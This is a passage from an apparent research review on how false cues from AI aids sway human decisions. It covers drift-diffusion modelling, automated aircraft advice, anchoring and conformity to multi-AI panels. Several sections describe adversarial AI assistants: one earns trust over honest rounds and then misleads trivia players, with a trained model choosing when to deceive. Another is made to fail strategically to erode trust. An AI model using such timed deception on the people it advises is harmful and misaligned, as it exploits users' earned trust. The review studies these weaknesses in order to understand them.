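Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with a preregistered plan (one filed in advance) and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to encode as false from the start. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically believe everything they understand, but rejecting implausible statements offers little protection if the adversary can choose cues that look plausible.

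*The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) is the closest repeat of the crime-report study. In its first experiment, 74 students listened to the reports, knowing that one speaker told the truth and the other read false statements. Half of them also had to count the forms of a common French verb. The false statements shifted judgements of the criminals by 0.48 standard deviations with the distraction and 0.57 without. The second experiment, with 43 students, went back to coloured text and a search for the digit 5, and the shifts were larger, at 1.35 standard deviations with the distraction and 1.00 without. The difference between the groups was not significant in either experiment.

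The labels did not fully protect either the distracted students or the others, and neither result supports the claim that labels work only for people who can concentrate. But the second experiment was a weak test of distraction. The distracted students had to press one of two keys for each set of digits and were correct on only 18% of trials, when guessing would have given about 50%. They must have left most of the sets unanswered, so they may have paid more attention to the reports than Pantazi and colleagues intended. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The first experiment is more convincing, because the distracted students did most of the counting and the false statements still swayed them no more than they swayed the other students.

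Pantazi and colleagues suspect that the problem arises after people have understood a statement, when they remember what it said but forget its label. The more false statements a student misremembered as true, the more those statements affected the student's judgements. The bias was much smaller when the researchers presented the statements one by one in a list instead of as a story. If they are right, the experiments are weaker evidence about fast cues than they seem, because a drone operator answers while the mark is still on the screen and has no time to forget that it may be false.

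The automatic-belief account still has defenders, including the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum. *Belief* explains their point that people who accept information while distracted go on to reason from it, as they would from a belief. The critics have shown that the effect depends on the type of statement, but not that distraction is harmless. In both the Hopi experiment and Hasson and colleagues' version of it, interrupted people forgot that some statements were false.

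### Distraction and deadlines

Later work on false information leaves open whether distraction weakens a warning. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes an experiment with about 400 people, some of whom read a correction of a false claim that was new to them. In a later test, those who had read the correction without distraction relied on the claim less than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction, but those who had read it while distracted did not. This looks like the pattern in the invented table, though finding a benefit in one group and none in another is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups differ.

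*Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* reports an experiment in which people judged headlines about COVID-19, some of them while holding digits in memory. The extra load made them slower but did not detectably raise the number of false headlines they accepted.

That slowing shows why distraction is a poor substitute for a deadline. Without a time limit, distracted people can make up for some of their lost attention by taking longer. A deadline does not divide attention, but it cuts off whatever people would have done with more time. An experiment on distraction could therefore understate the effect of haste, or find effects that haste does not have.

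People tend to judge a statement true if they have seen it before. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) tested whether time pressure makes people rely more on this feeling of familiarity. The researchers expected that it would, but in three experiments it did not. Familiarity is only one way for a false statement to gain influence, but an adversary can use it easily, since an agent can repeat a statement as many times as needed.

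These experiments only make it plausible that a warning works less well when people can't give it their attention. The large gap in prison terms comes from 35 people, and the closest replications did not reproduce it.

### An AI described as harmful

A warning can also fail earlier, if people read it but still expect the AI to help them. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested people's expectations using a fast task and an AI that did not exist. They told 64 people that the AI would adjust the pace of the task to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers measured. On each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants had up to 1.5 seconds to say which of two letters it was. Each person did 200 trials with the supposed AI on and 200 with it off.

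Half the participants read that the AI system had improved people's performance, and the others read that it had worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable. Both groups still expected to do better with it. Averaged over estimates from before and after the task, participants put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off, and the description they had read made no detectable difference.

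Participants did slightly better with the AI on, answering in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and getting 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Reading that the system would harm their performance had no detectable effect on their overall speed or accuracy, and they did not slow down to take more care.

Kloft and colleagues then ran an online survey of 90 people that used only the negative description. Roughly half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The others expected to get about 20 more letters right out of 200 with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer the questions expected an advantage of under 3 letters, which was not distinguishable from zero, but they still expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI.

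The fake AI gave no advice, so these experiments could not test whether people follow or resist a false cue. The experiments do suggest that a researcher who finds a warning useless under a deadline should first check whether people took it in. Most of those who got the disclaimer in Li and colleagues' office tasks apparently did not. A deadline can interfere with reading a warning or with using it, and an interface can avoid the first problem by giving the warning before the time limit begins.

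### Bidding against a machine

People sometimes act on a description of an artificial opponent in a fast contest. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid in live auctions, each against another person or an AI agent. The prize was worth 100 points, and every bid raised the price by 5. Both players had to pay their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. A player who had bid 95 against 100 would lose 95 points by giving up but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, which is how prices climb past the value of the prize.

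Before the 30 rounds, participants read a true description of whom they faced or might face. Compared with telling people nothing about their opponent, saying that it was or might be a human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, while the prospect of an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect. These estimates hold the actual opponent constant, so they reflect the description rather than how the opponent played.

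The descriptions did not detectably change how fast people responded when the opponent had just outbid them. When the description included the optimising machine as a possible opponent, people were an estimated 3.9% faster, but the margin of error ran from about 10% slower to 19% faster, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Facing the optimising agent made people about 21% slower, whatever the description. Ferraz and Houf connect this with the slower pace of the agents, which typically took 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 seconds for human opponents.

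The description of the optimising machine mostly changed what people did when they were already ahead. They raised their own leading bid about 0.7 fewer times per round, but responded to being outbid only 0.2 fewer times, a difference that was not significant. The 10-second time limit applied only to the player who was behind. So what people knew about the opponent affected the optional bids they could make without time pressure, and had little effect on the bids they had to make within the limit.

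That would fit the idea that awareness needs time, but the evidence is weak, and Ferraz and Houf call this analysis exploratory. Players who are behind also have a strong financial reason to keep bidding, which could explain why the description hardly affected them. The researchers assigned the descriptions by session, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results. Lower bids also don't show better resistance, because the agents sent no false cues and participants only decided how hard to compete.

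People also did not always believe what they read. Of those correctly told that they were facing a human, 61.4% guessed afterwards that it had been an AI.

### Robots in an evacuation

In an emergency, people may have to decide quickly whether to follow an adviser they have good reason to doubt. The best-known experiments are from Robinette and colleagues' 2016 work on overtrust in evacuation robots. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, reports that people in an evacuation will follow a robot even when it is faulty, and that many of the factors behind this remain unexplored.

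The finding that people followed a faulty robot in an emergency is often used as an example of urgency overriding good sense. Supporting that claim would require a comparison group that saw the same faults but had to find an exit with no alarm. If that group followed the robot too, the emergency would not be the reason. People in an unfamiliar building may also think that a robot with a poor record still knows the exits better than they do.

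The later experiments described here did not compare people who had been warned about the robot with people who had not. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, filmed 14 people during a physical evacuation to predict their movements, so the study is not a replication of the earlier finding. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a setup in which a robot leads people to a cubicle to read an article. When the alarm sounds, they can follow it to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they came. In a related simulation, people had to choose between the robot and a crowd running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. An alarm evidently does not make people obey a robot regardless of what is happening around them.

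## At which stage of a decision does a false cue act?

A false cue could make people lean towards an answer before they look at the evidence, or it could distort how they take in the evidence as they look. Speed pressure should strengthen the first effect, because people have less time to overcome their initial leaning, and weaken the second, because the distortion has less time to build up. Psychologists try to tell the two apart with the drift-diffusion model, the best-known evidence accumulation model, which predicts both the answers people give and how long they take.

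### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose someone has to decide whether an object is a target. In the model, a single number represents the balance of evidence. It starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves up or down as the person takes in evidence. When it reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer. Four quantities describe the process:

- The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards the correct answer. It is high for a clear image and close to zero for a murky one.
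- The boundary separation, *a*, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person sets them far apart and so demands more evidence.
- The starting point, *z*, is where the evidence begins, measured here from the boundary for the wrong answer. Someone with no leaning starts halfway, at *a*/2.
- The non-decision time covers seeing the object and pressing the button. It lengthens the response but has no effect on accuracy.

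*A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* divides the process into small time steps. In each step, the evidence changes by the drift multiplied by the length of the step, plus random noise. People make mistakes because the noise can carry the evidence to the wrong boundary even when the drift points toward the correct one.

Speed pressure mainly reduces *a*. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues, 2024) explains that people who emphasise speed have boundaries closer to the starting point, so they answer sooner and noise produces more errors. This is how the model accounts for the speed-accuracy trade-off.

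If the noise is set to 1, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

where e is about 2.718.

### A worked example

For a cautious person with *a* = 2 and a drift of 1, the evidence starts at *z* = 1 when there is no cue, and the formula gives 0.865/0.982, or 88% correct. If a false cue moves the start to 0.6, closer to the wrong answer, the numerator falls to 0.699 and accuracy to 71%.

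A hurried person with *a* = 1 starts at 0.5 and is right 73% of the time without a cue. If a false cue moves the start by the same 0.4, to 0.1, accuracy falls to 21%. If it instead moves the start by the same proportion of the distance between the boundaries, to 0.3, accuracy falls to 52%.

A cue that instead halves the drift, without changing the starting point, lowers the cautious person's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the hurried person's by 11.

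| | Cautious (*a* = 2) | Hurried (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 88% | 73% |
| False cue moves the start by 0.4 | 71% (cost 17 points) | 21% (cost 52 points) |
| False cue moves the start by a fifth of *a* | 71% (cost 17 points) | 52% (cost 21 points) |
| False cue halves the drift | 73% (cost 15 points) | 62% (cost 11 points) |

*Accuracy and false-cue cost according to the formula, with a drift of 1 before any cue.*

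Haste therefore increases the effect of a bias in the starting point and reduces the effect of a bias in the drift, so an experimenter could tell which is at work by measuring how much a false cue lowers accuracy with and without a deadline. For a halved drift, however, haste reduces the loss only once accuracy without the cue is below about 90%. With *a* = 4, people are right 98% of the time without the cue, and halving the drift lowers their accuracy by only 10 points, because even a weak drift usually leads to the right answer given enough time. Going from *a* = 4 to *a* = 2 would increase that loss. If a cue is strong enough to reverse the drift, say from 1 to −0.5, looking for longer makes accuracy worse, and the cue lowers it by 35 points for the hurried person and 61 for the cautious one.

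For the hurried person, it matters a lot whether the cue moves the starting point by a fixed amount or in proportion to the distance between the boundaries. Someone who weighed the cue rationally would move it by a fixed amount, because the best shift does not depend on the boundaries. If a share *p* of cues are right, that shift is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) divided by 2*v*. A shift of 0.4 is best for a cue that is right 69% of the time. With this cue and shift, the cautious person is right on 96% of trials with true cues and 71% of trials with false ones. Their overall accuracy is 88%, the same as without the cue, but they decide about a fifth faster.

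With a more reliable cue, the best shift can move the start all the way to the boundary, and the person should then copy the cue without looking. This happens when the cue is right more often than the person would be alone, which means more than 88% of the time with *a* = 2 and more than 73% with *a* = 1. A hurried person therefore has good reason to copy cues that a patient person would check, and an adversary with a decent record can exploit that.

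Response times offer a second way to distinguish the accounts. This simple model predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long on average when the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries. If it starts close to the wrong boundary, errors are faster than correct answers because the evidence has less distance to cover. Most researchers rely on this difference when they fit the model, which means finding the values of *v*, *a*, *z* and the non-decision time that best reproduce people's answers and response times.

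### Choices made by other people

Many of these fits concern people who see what others have chosen, with no AI involved, but the task in *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* (Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren, 2018) resembles the drone studies. Sixty-nine people had up to 2.5 seconds to say whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Two arrows on top of the dots showed what two other players had supposedly answered. The researchers set the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time when the arrows pointed in opposite directions.

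Accuracy rose when both arrows pointed the right way and fell when both pointed the wrong way. In the fitted models, the arrows moved the starting point but did not detectably change the drift. The drift changed only when the researchers added a rule about agreeing or disagreeing with the other players. It fell most clearly when the rule was to go against the arrows and anyone who broke it and answered wrongly would cost the other players money.

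Germar and colleagues had found the opposite in papers from 2014 and 2016, in which social influence changed the drift. Toelch and colleagues suggest that this is because the choices shown in those experiments were no better than chance. People could learn nothing from these choices, so anyone who followed them did so to conform. The arrows, by contrast, were supposedly about as reliable as the players.

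However, the arrows were less reliable than that. Both pointed the right way on 40% of trials and the wrong way on 30%, so when they agreed, they were right only 57% of the time. Two independent players who were each right 70% of the time would be right about 84% of the time when they agreed. Players received no feedback, so they could not find this out. If useful information moves the start and social pressure moves the drift, the distinction must depend on how useful people believe the information to be.

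In *Earlier social information has a stronger influence on judgments*, Tump, Wollny-Huttarsch and colleagues (2024) varied when social information arrived to distinguish the two accounts. People saw a square of orange and blue dots for one second and had to judge which colour covered more of it. The square then disappeared, and during a four-second wait they saw another person's choice, either early or late. The timing should not matter if that choice causes a single, lasting shift in the balance of evidence, but an early choice should have more influence if it adds to the drift, because it has longer to act.

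In the first experiment, 74 people were right 69.1% of the time alone and 46.5% after seeing a wrong choice. In the second, accuracy among 203 people fell from 67.3% to 47.2%. Early choices had slightly more influence than late ones. The best-fitting model included both a sudden shift and a change in drift, and the shift was about four times as large as the total the drift added by the time people answered.

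Even the drift's small contribution is uncertain. Tump and colleagues point out that people may give a quick choice more weight because they take it as a sign that the other person found the question easy. That would produce a larger shift and no drift. Participants also answered at a fixed moment, so the fits rely on confidence ratings, not response times. Because the square had already disappeared, nobody could examine it in a biased way. A cue on an object still in view has more opportunity to affect the drift.

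The drift played a larger part in an earlier experiment by Tump, Pleskac and Kurvers (2020) on information cascades, in which people copy those who answered before them and a mistake can spread through a whole group. Participants could wait to see what others chose. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Collective Mind*, people who were more confident in their own view had a more extreme starting point, other people's choices changed the drift, and the boundaries reflected how willing someone was to wait. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* also attributes a partner's influence mainly to the drift, but its models covered only the revised answers people gave after answering once and seeing what their partner thought.

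In both these experiments, people's first impressions had set the starting point before the social information arrived. This timing could explain part of the disagreement, since information that arrives midway cannot change the starting point. It does not explain the conflict between Germar's group and Toelch's, because both showed other people's choices before or alongside the image.

### Advice from an automated aid

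The most direct evidence on automated cues comes from *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close. They had 8 seconds per pair but usually took about 2. In half of the blocks, automated advice appeared beside the aircraft as the word "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF". The advice was right 90% of the time, and participants knew it could be wrong.

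Participants were right 94% of the time with true advice, 73% with false advice, and 89% on matched trials without advice. False advice therefore lowered accuracy by 16 points, and the unaided trials make this figure more trustworthy than those from the drone studies. False advice also slowed correct answers, from an average of 2.02 seconds without advice to 2.48 seconds. True advice did not make participants faster.

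Strickland and colleagues fitted a race model, which keeps a separate tally of evidence for each answer. The first tally to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice can speed up the tally for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the tally for the other answer (inhibition). Strong excitation could trigger a response before a person had looked at the aircraft, but inhibition cannot, because the recommended answer's tally still needs evidence from the aircraft to reach its threshold.

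The fits showed a little excitation, much more inhibition, and almost no change in the thresholds. A reviewer suggested that people might read the advice first and give the recommended answer a head start, like a shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model. The researchers tested a version of the model with this head start and found no support for it. So the advice acted mainly on how people accumulated evidence, which corresponds roughly to a bias in the drift.

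The payments may have encouraged this. Accepting wrong advice cost participants nine times as much as rejecting good advice, and the instructions included a warning that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be substantially greater. This scheme rewards checking, an incentive that most users of AI systems don't have. Participants who gained more from true advice also tended to lose more from false advice (a correlation of 0.79), as one would expect if both effects come from the same willingness to use advice.

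The result also depends on how accurate the aid is. In *Automated decision aids* (2023), which used the same kind of task, people treated an aid that was right 75% of the time mainly as an adviser. When it was right 95% of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from its recommendation, and did so more if they trusted it more. An adversary that gives accurate recommendations for long enough could thus gain the kind of influence that can trigger a response on its own.

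A later analysis gives weaker support for inhibition. In *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to an experiment in which people sometimes also had to watch for certain aircraft call signs. The model fitted much worse without excitation and inhibition. But when people had only the main task, the Bayes factor for inhibition was 1.001, so the data were about as likely without inhibition as with it, although another statistic from the same analysis did favour an effect. With the extra task, the Bayes factor was 547, which is very strong evidence for inhibition. Thresholds were also lower when people had the aid, so they needed less evidence before answering, much as people in a hurry do.

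The findings do not agree on a single stage. Toelch's arrows shifted the starting point, while the other person's choice in Tump's later experiments acted mostly as a sudden shift. Germar's group, the cascade experiment and the partner study found changes in drift, and the aircraft studies found changes in accumulation. The aircraft studies are the closest to an AI cue on a screen, so a drift bias is the better guess for an aid that people use with care. If that is right, a deadline should often reduce the points lost to a false cue. People who copy a trusted cue at a glance are more likely to fit the starting-point account, in which a deadline increases that loss.

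None of these experiments varied the deadline, which would have been the clearest test, and the deadline experiments with AI advice either had too few false cues or did not fit such models. Based on their 2021 results, Strickland and colleagues warn that an imperfect aid may be a bad idea when time is short, because false advice slows people down. Someone who needs an extra half-second to reject a false cue may run out of time.

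### Overriding a prepared answer

That extra half-second is a typical sign of response conflict, which arises when two sources of information prompt different responses. Psychologists often study it with the flanker task, which Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. People press one key if the middle letter of a row is S and another if it is H. They are slower and make more mistakes with HHSHH than with SSSSS, because the outer Hs prompt the wrong response.

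Strickland and colleagues compare their aircraft results with those from the Stroop task, another conflict task, in which people name the ink colour of printed words. The word "red" in green ink slows them down a lot, but the word "green" in green ink speeds them up only a little. Wrong automated advice likewise slowed responses much more than correct advice sped them up. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by a difference between the tasks: people in a Stroop task try to ignore the word, whereas the aircraft advice was usually right and people were supposed to use it.

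The 2026 guide distinguishes two kinds of control that could keep a person from giving the response suggested by a false cue. Proactive control acts in advance, for example by raising the threshold for a response that is likely to be premature. Reactive control begins only when the critical event appears, and it suppresses the competing response.

In the drift-diffusion example, a cue shifts the cautious person's starting point by 0.4. Suppose this person uses proactive control, demanding more evidence for whatever the AI recommends, and so moves that boundary 0.4 further away. With a false cue, accuracy recovers from 71% to 87%, but the average decision takes a third longer. With a true cue, accuracy barely changes (from 96% to 95%), but the average decision takes 70% longer. The drawback of this kind of caution is almost entirely the extra time, which a deadline may not allow.

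Reactive control takes time within the trial because the person has to notice that the cue and the object disagree, hold back the prepared response and let evidence for the other answer build up. If the deadline comes first, they may press the wrong key even though they would have corrected themselves a moment later. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for their drone operators, whose brain signals they interpret as evidence of a correct perception that did not guide the response.

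### What fits and brain signals leave open

The model's parameters do not necessarily correspond to stages in the brain, because a bias in the drift can be strategic as well as sensory. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* uses a common interpretation, in which a shifted starting point reflects a bias in deciding and a changed drift reflects a bias in sensory processing. On that interpretation, the aircraft advice changed how people saw the aircraft. However, in *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (2019), people adopted a more liberal or a more conservative policy for reporting targets, and a model in which this policy biased the drift fitted better than one in which it shifted the starting point.

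Finding out what people see takes a different kind of measurement. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023) used a line-length task and tried to push people towards answering "short" or "long" with a visual illusion, unequal payoffs, or one answer that was correct more often than the other. People also reproduced the line they had seen, and only these reproductions established that the payoffs and the unequal frequencies had not changed perception. The fits to automated advice include no such measure of perception.

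A fitted model can place an effect at a stage of the decision where it could not have occurred. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues reanalysed data on whether people would share news headlines. In their model, people started out leaning towards sharing, more so for misleading headlines than for reliable ones, and then drifted towards not sharing. But the starting point describes people before they have taken in any evidence, when they cannot yet know whether a headline is misleading. The difference more likely reflects a first impression from the opening words than an impulse that reflection corrects, which would mean that haste spreads misinformation. The data also included answers that took up to 100 seconds, and the model is best suited to much quicker decisions.

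Toelch and colleagues acknowledge that a shifted starting point implies people took in the arrows before the dots, even though both appeared together and nobody tracked where people looked. A good fit shows only that the data are consistent with a shifted start, and that this explanation fits better than the alternatives the researchers tried. Their six models varied the start and the drift, and none described a person who copies the arrows on some trials and ignores them on others.

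Brain recordings can add information about timing, but researchers often dispute what they mean. *From DDMs to DNNs* (Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth, 2023) notes that researchers have challenged one proposed marker of accumulating evidence, a positive voltage over the top and back of the head. It adds that perceiving, evaluating and preparing a response overlap in time and in the brain regions involved. An early signal is therefore not necessarily perceptual.

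Brain signals that follow errors are also hard to interpret. About 50 milliseconds after a person makes a mistake in the flanker task, a negative voltage appears over the front of the head. Stites and colleagues list error processing, conflict monitoring and cognitive control as common explanations, and say that no component of the brain's response is specific to trust in automation. They had people watch a simulated algorithm do the task. De Visser and colleagues had earlier found that a positive signal after the algorithm's errors was larger when the algorithm was more reliable. Stites and colleagues found no such difference in that signal, but found one in a later signal.

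A brain signal that reliably appears when people follow a false cue could still be a consequence of the decision. To show that brain activity causes the behaviour, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Modulating the Activity of vmPFC Regulates Informational Social Conformity* (2020), researchers passed a weak current through the scalp over the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. Participants sided with a majority that disagreed with them 48% of the time under one direction of current and 36% of the time under a sham treatment. Reversing the current made no difference compared with the sham. In *Transcranial stimulation over right inferior frontal gyrus increases the weight given to private information during sequential decision-making* (2018), stimulating a different frontal region made people rely more on their own information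 and less on the choices of people before them.

These results are better evidence of cause than any model fit or recording, but they concern brain regions and the influence of other people. They do not show whether the current changed the starting point, the drift or the control needed to override a prepared answer.

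## Why do people follow an AI that they distrust?

People can distrust an AI in general and still choose to follow a particular answer. Someone with a low opinion of an adviser may still think it is more likely than they are to be right this time. Whether following it is sensible depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are.

### When following is the better bet

Suppose that a person choosing between two answers is right 75% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The AI is right and the person wrong on 20% of trials (0.80 × 0.25), and the reverse happens on 15% (0.75 × 0.20). So they disagree on 35% of trials, and the AI is right in 57% of those (20/35). A person who knows nothing else about a trial should therefore choose the AI's answer whenever they disagree. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the person would be right in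 67% of disagreements and should always keep their own answer.

A person who always defers to the better AI gets 80% of answers right, five points more than they would alone, but gets every false-cue trial wrong. False cues therefore lower their accuracy by 75 points, the largest drop possible for this person, even though deferring is sensible.

People usually know a little more than that, because they feel surer on some trials than on others. Suppose the same person is sure on half the trials and right on 95% of those, and unsure on the other half and right on 55%. The best policy is to keep the sure answers and follow the AI on the rest, which raises overall accuracy to 87.5%. On trials with false cues, this policy still lowers the person's accuracy from 75% to 47.5%.

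For a single decision, a person can distrust an AI and still be right to follow it when they have little idea of the answer. Suppose they think there is a 31% chance that an attacker has taken over the AI and made it wrong every time. The AI's expected accuracy is then 80% × 0.69, or about 55%, the same as the person's own accuracy when unsure. If they think sabotage is any less likely than that, following the AI is the better choice. A general warning raises suspicion but doesn't identify the false cues, so people can't use it to follow only the good ones.

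People do not follow this policy closely. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet their partner again. Each person judged 50 cases of one type, first alone and then after seeing predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs. People alone were right 64% of the time and each AI was right 70% of the time, so if their errors were independent, a single AI would have been right in 57% of the cases where it disagreed with a person.

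People advised by a single AI switched to its answer in 54% of disagreements about income, 33% about reoffending and 43% about dating. On average, they followed it less than the calculation recommends. They were also poor at judging when to follow it. In the dating task, they switched 42% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 44% of the time when the AI was wrong and they were right. In the other two tasks, they switched to correct answers only 8 or 9 percentage points more often than to wrong ones.

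This rational explanation can justify almost any behaviour if people hold convenient beliefs. In the drone missions of Holbrook and colleagues, people thought that a robot giving random verdicts was better at the task than they were, which made deferring to it reasonable but also disastrous. Vicente and Matute's third experiment is harder to explain this way, because warned participants often copied the AI's mistakes on pictures that people without the AI nearly always got right. Perhaps they did not know how accurate they would have been on their own. Clear evidence against the rational explanation would come from people who had learned through feedback that they were more accurate than the AI and still followed it.

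### Advice known to be useless

Researchers can test the first explanation by giving people worthless advice and telling them it is worthless, since the rational response is to ignore it. *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments that did this. People still moved their estimates towards the advice, and the effect remained when the analysis accounted for deliberate use of it.

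The researchers attributed this to anchoring, in which an answer people have already seen influences their own. Psychologists have known of the effect since the 1970s. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found that irrelevant numbers influenced people's estimates and that people had difficulty avoiding this even when forewarned. People who knew a lot about the question were less susceptible, which suggests that people rely on an anchor partly because they lack knowledge.

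Professional experience may not fill that gap. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but their judgements moved towards the listed prices as much as those of undergraduates did. This is weaker evidence than the work on useless advice, because an asking price is normally some indication of what a house is worth. The agents were right to take the prices into account if they had no reason to distrust them.

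It is unclear how far anchoring applies to a coloured mark on a screen. Someone estimating a quantity can move a tenth of the way towards a bad number, but someone choosing between "target" and "non-target" must pick one. A small influence will therefore change the answer only when the person was nearly undecided. The rational explanation also predicts that false cues will do most harm when people are undecided, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary experiment.

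An experimenter could test the rational explanation against anchoring by choosing each cue with a coin toss and telling people so. If false cues still lowered accuracy, the rational explanation would be wrong for those people. If they had no effect, anchoring would be an unlikely explanation of what happens with real aids. The deepfake experiments are the closest to this test, since many participants who accepted that a video was fake still relied on it, but they were judging a fictional official and had no other evidence.

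### Trust earned early and lost late

People may also follow an AI because it was reliable until recently. The trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) is the main evidence that an adversary can take advantage of this. The 75 players did not know the assistant was hostile. In each round, they answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, talked it over and then divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer.

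After ten honest rounds, 12 teams faced an adversary that used a simple psychological model of trust, and 13 faced one that used a neural network trained on data from players. Average scores dropped under both, but the drop was significant only for the neural network (p < 0.01, against p = 0.12 for the simpler model). Players did become suspicious, and against the neural network they gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers as the game went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust an unreliable AI, but only after it has done substantial harm.

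The experiment does not show that the honest rounds made the attack work, because every team had them. Testing that would require some teams to face a hostile assistant from the first round. No team played 25 honest rounds either, so tiredness or a change in the questions, whose difficulty the players chose, could account for part of the drop. Comparing the two adversaries avoids this second problem, since both groups played for equally long. Scores were significantly lower under the neural network (p < 0.05), so at least the choice of when to mislead made a difference.

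Musaffar and colleagues also gave the records of these games to several language models and had them distribute the influence points in place of the players. The attacks significantly lowered every model's score, which suggests that the weakness is not unique to human psychology. Relying on an adviser's past accuracy is ordinarily sensible, but it exposes a judge to anyone who can control that record. Earned trust is therefore a version of the rational explanation in which the evidence is good at first and later becomes misleading.

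One objection to this explanation is that people soon stop relying on an AI once they catch its errors. Fan and colleagues therefore call attacks on AI aids self-limiting. They also found little research on the matter, judging that only nine of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks published between 2021 and 2025 dealt seriously with the people using the system.

*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, studied an imagined attacker who wanted people to stop using a good AI. The 225 participants identified birds in photographs, choosing among nine kinds, with help from an AI that was normally right 96% of the time. The researchers made it fail on 5 of the first 16 photographs. For some participants these were random, and for others they were photographs on which people usually feel sure of their own answer. Everyone then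 judged ten more photographs, on which the AI was always right.

People whose AI had failed on the easy photographs agreed with it less often afterwards. The difference was significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation between people. Whether the wrong answer was random or the least plausible available made no significant difference. People seem to judge an AI partly by whether it agrees with them when they are sure, which implies that errors on questions they cannot answer do less to warn them.

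Trust fell marginally more in the group that saw the AI fail on easy photographs, but when people disagreed with the AI, the two groups switched to its answer about equally often. Lower trust therefore did not clearly reduce following where it would matter most. This null result is weak evidence because there were only ten photographs per person, but it is what one would expect if people follow an AI they trust less whenever they have no better idea.

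Earned trust better explains how people come to follow an AI they ought to distrust than why they follow one they already distrust. An experiment would refute this explanation if it varied only the AI's early accuracy, kept the later false cues the same, and found that people's accuracy dropped as much after they had seen a good record as after a poor one.

### Several AIs that agree

People who distrust one AI may still go along with three that give the same answer. People may conform to a human group because they think the majority is more likely to be right (informational conformity) or because they want to avoid standing out (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, people made an easy visual judgment after everyone around them had given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group on 37% of trials.

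Tsuchiya and Baba's panels of three AIs sometimes agreed and sometimes split two to one. People were much more likely to give up a correct answer when all three AIs were wrong than when only two were.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 68% | 35% |

*Average share of correct first answers that people abandoned when most of a three-AI panel was wrong, calculated from the results of Tsuchiya and Baba.*

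A single dissenting AI roughly halved the harm. Agreement among the AIs mattered, not their number alone, since people with three or five AIs did not switch to the majority's answer significantly more often than people with one.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the effect of unanimous advice as overreliance, but a person with no desire to conform would also give more weight to a unanimous panel. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a unanimous panel is right about 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority only 70%. When a person who is right 64% of the time disagrees with the panel, the panel would be right 88% of the time if it was unanimous and 57% if it was split. The true gap was probably smaller, because the AIs were simple decision trees built from the same 500 cases and must have shared some mistakes, though participants had little way of knowing that.

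The other results also suggest that people were weighing evidence. After a disagreement with a unanimous panel, their final answers were correct 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 47% to 51% with a split panel. The wrong answers that unanimous panels corrected therefore offset the correct answers that people gave up. Participants reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. When Tsuchiya and Baba presented the AIs as more human-like in a second study, which should have increased any social pressure, conformity did not rise on average.

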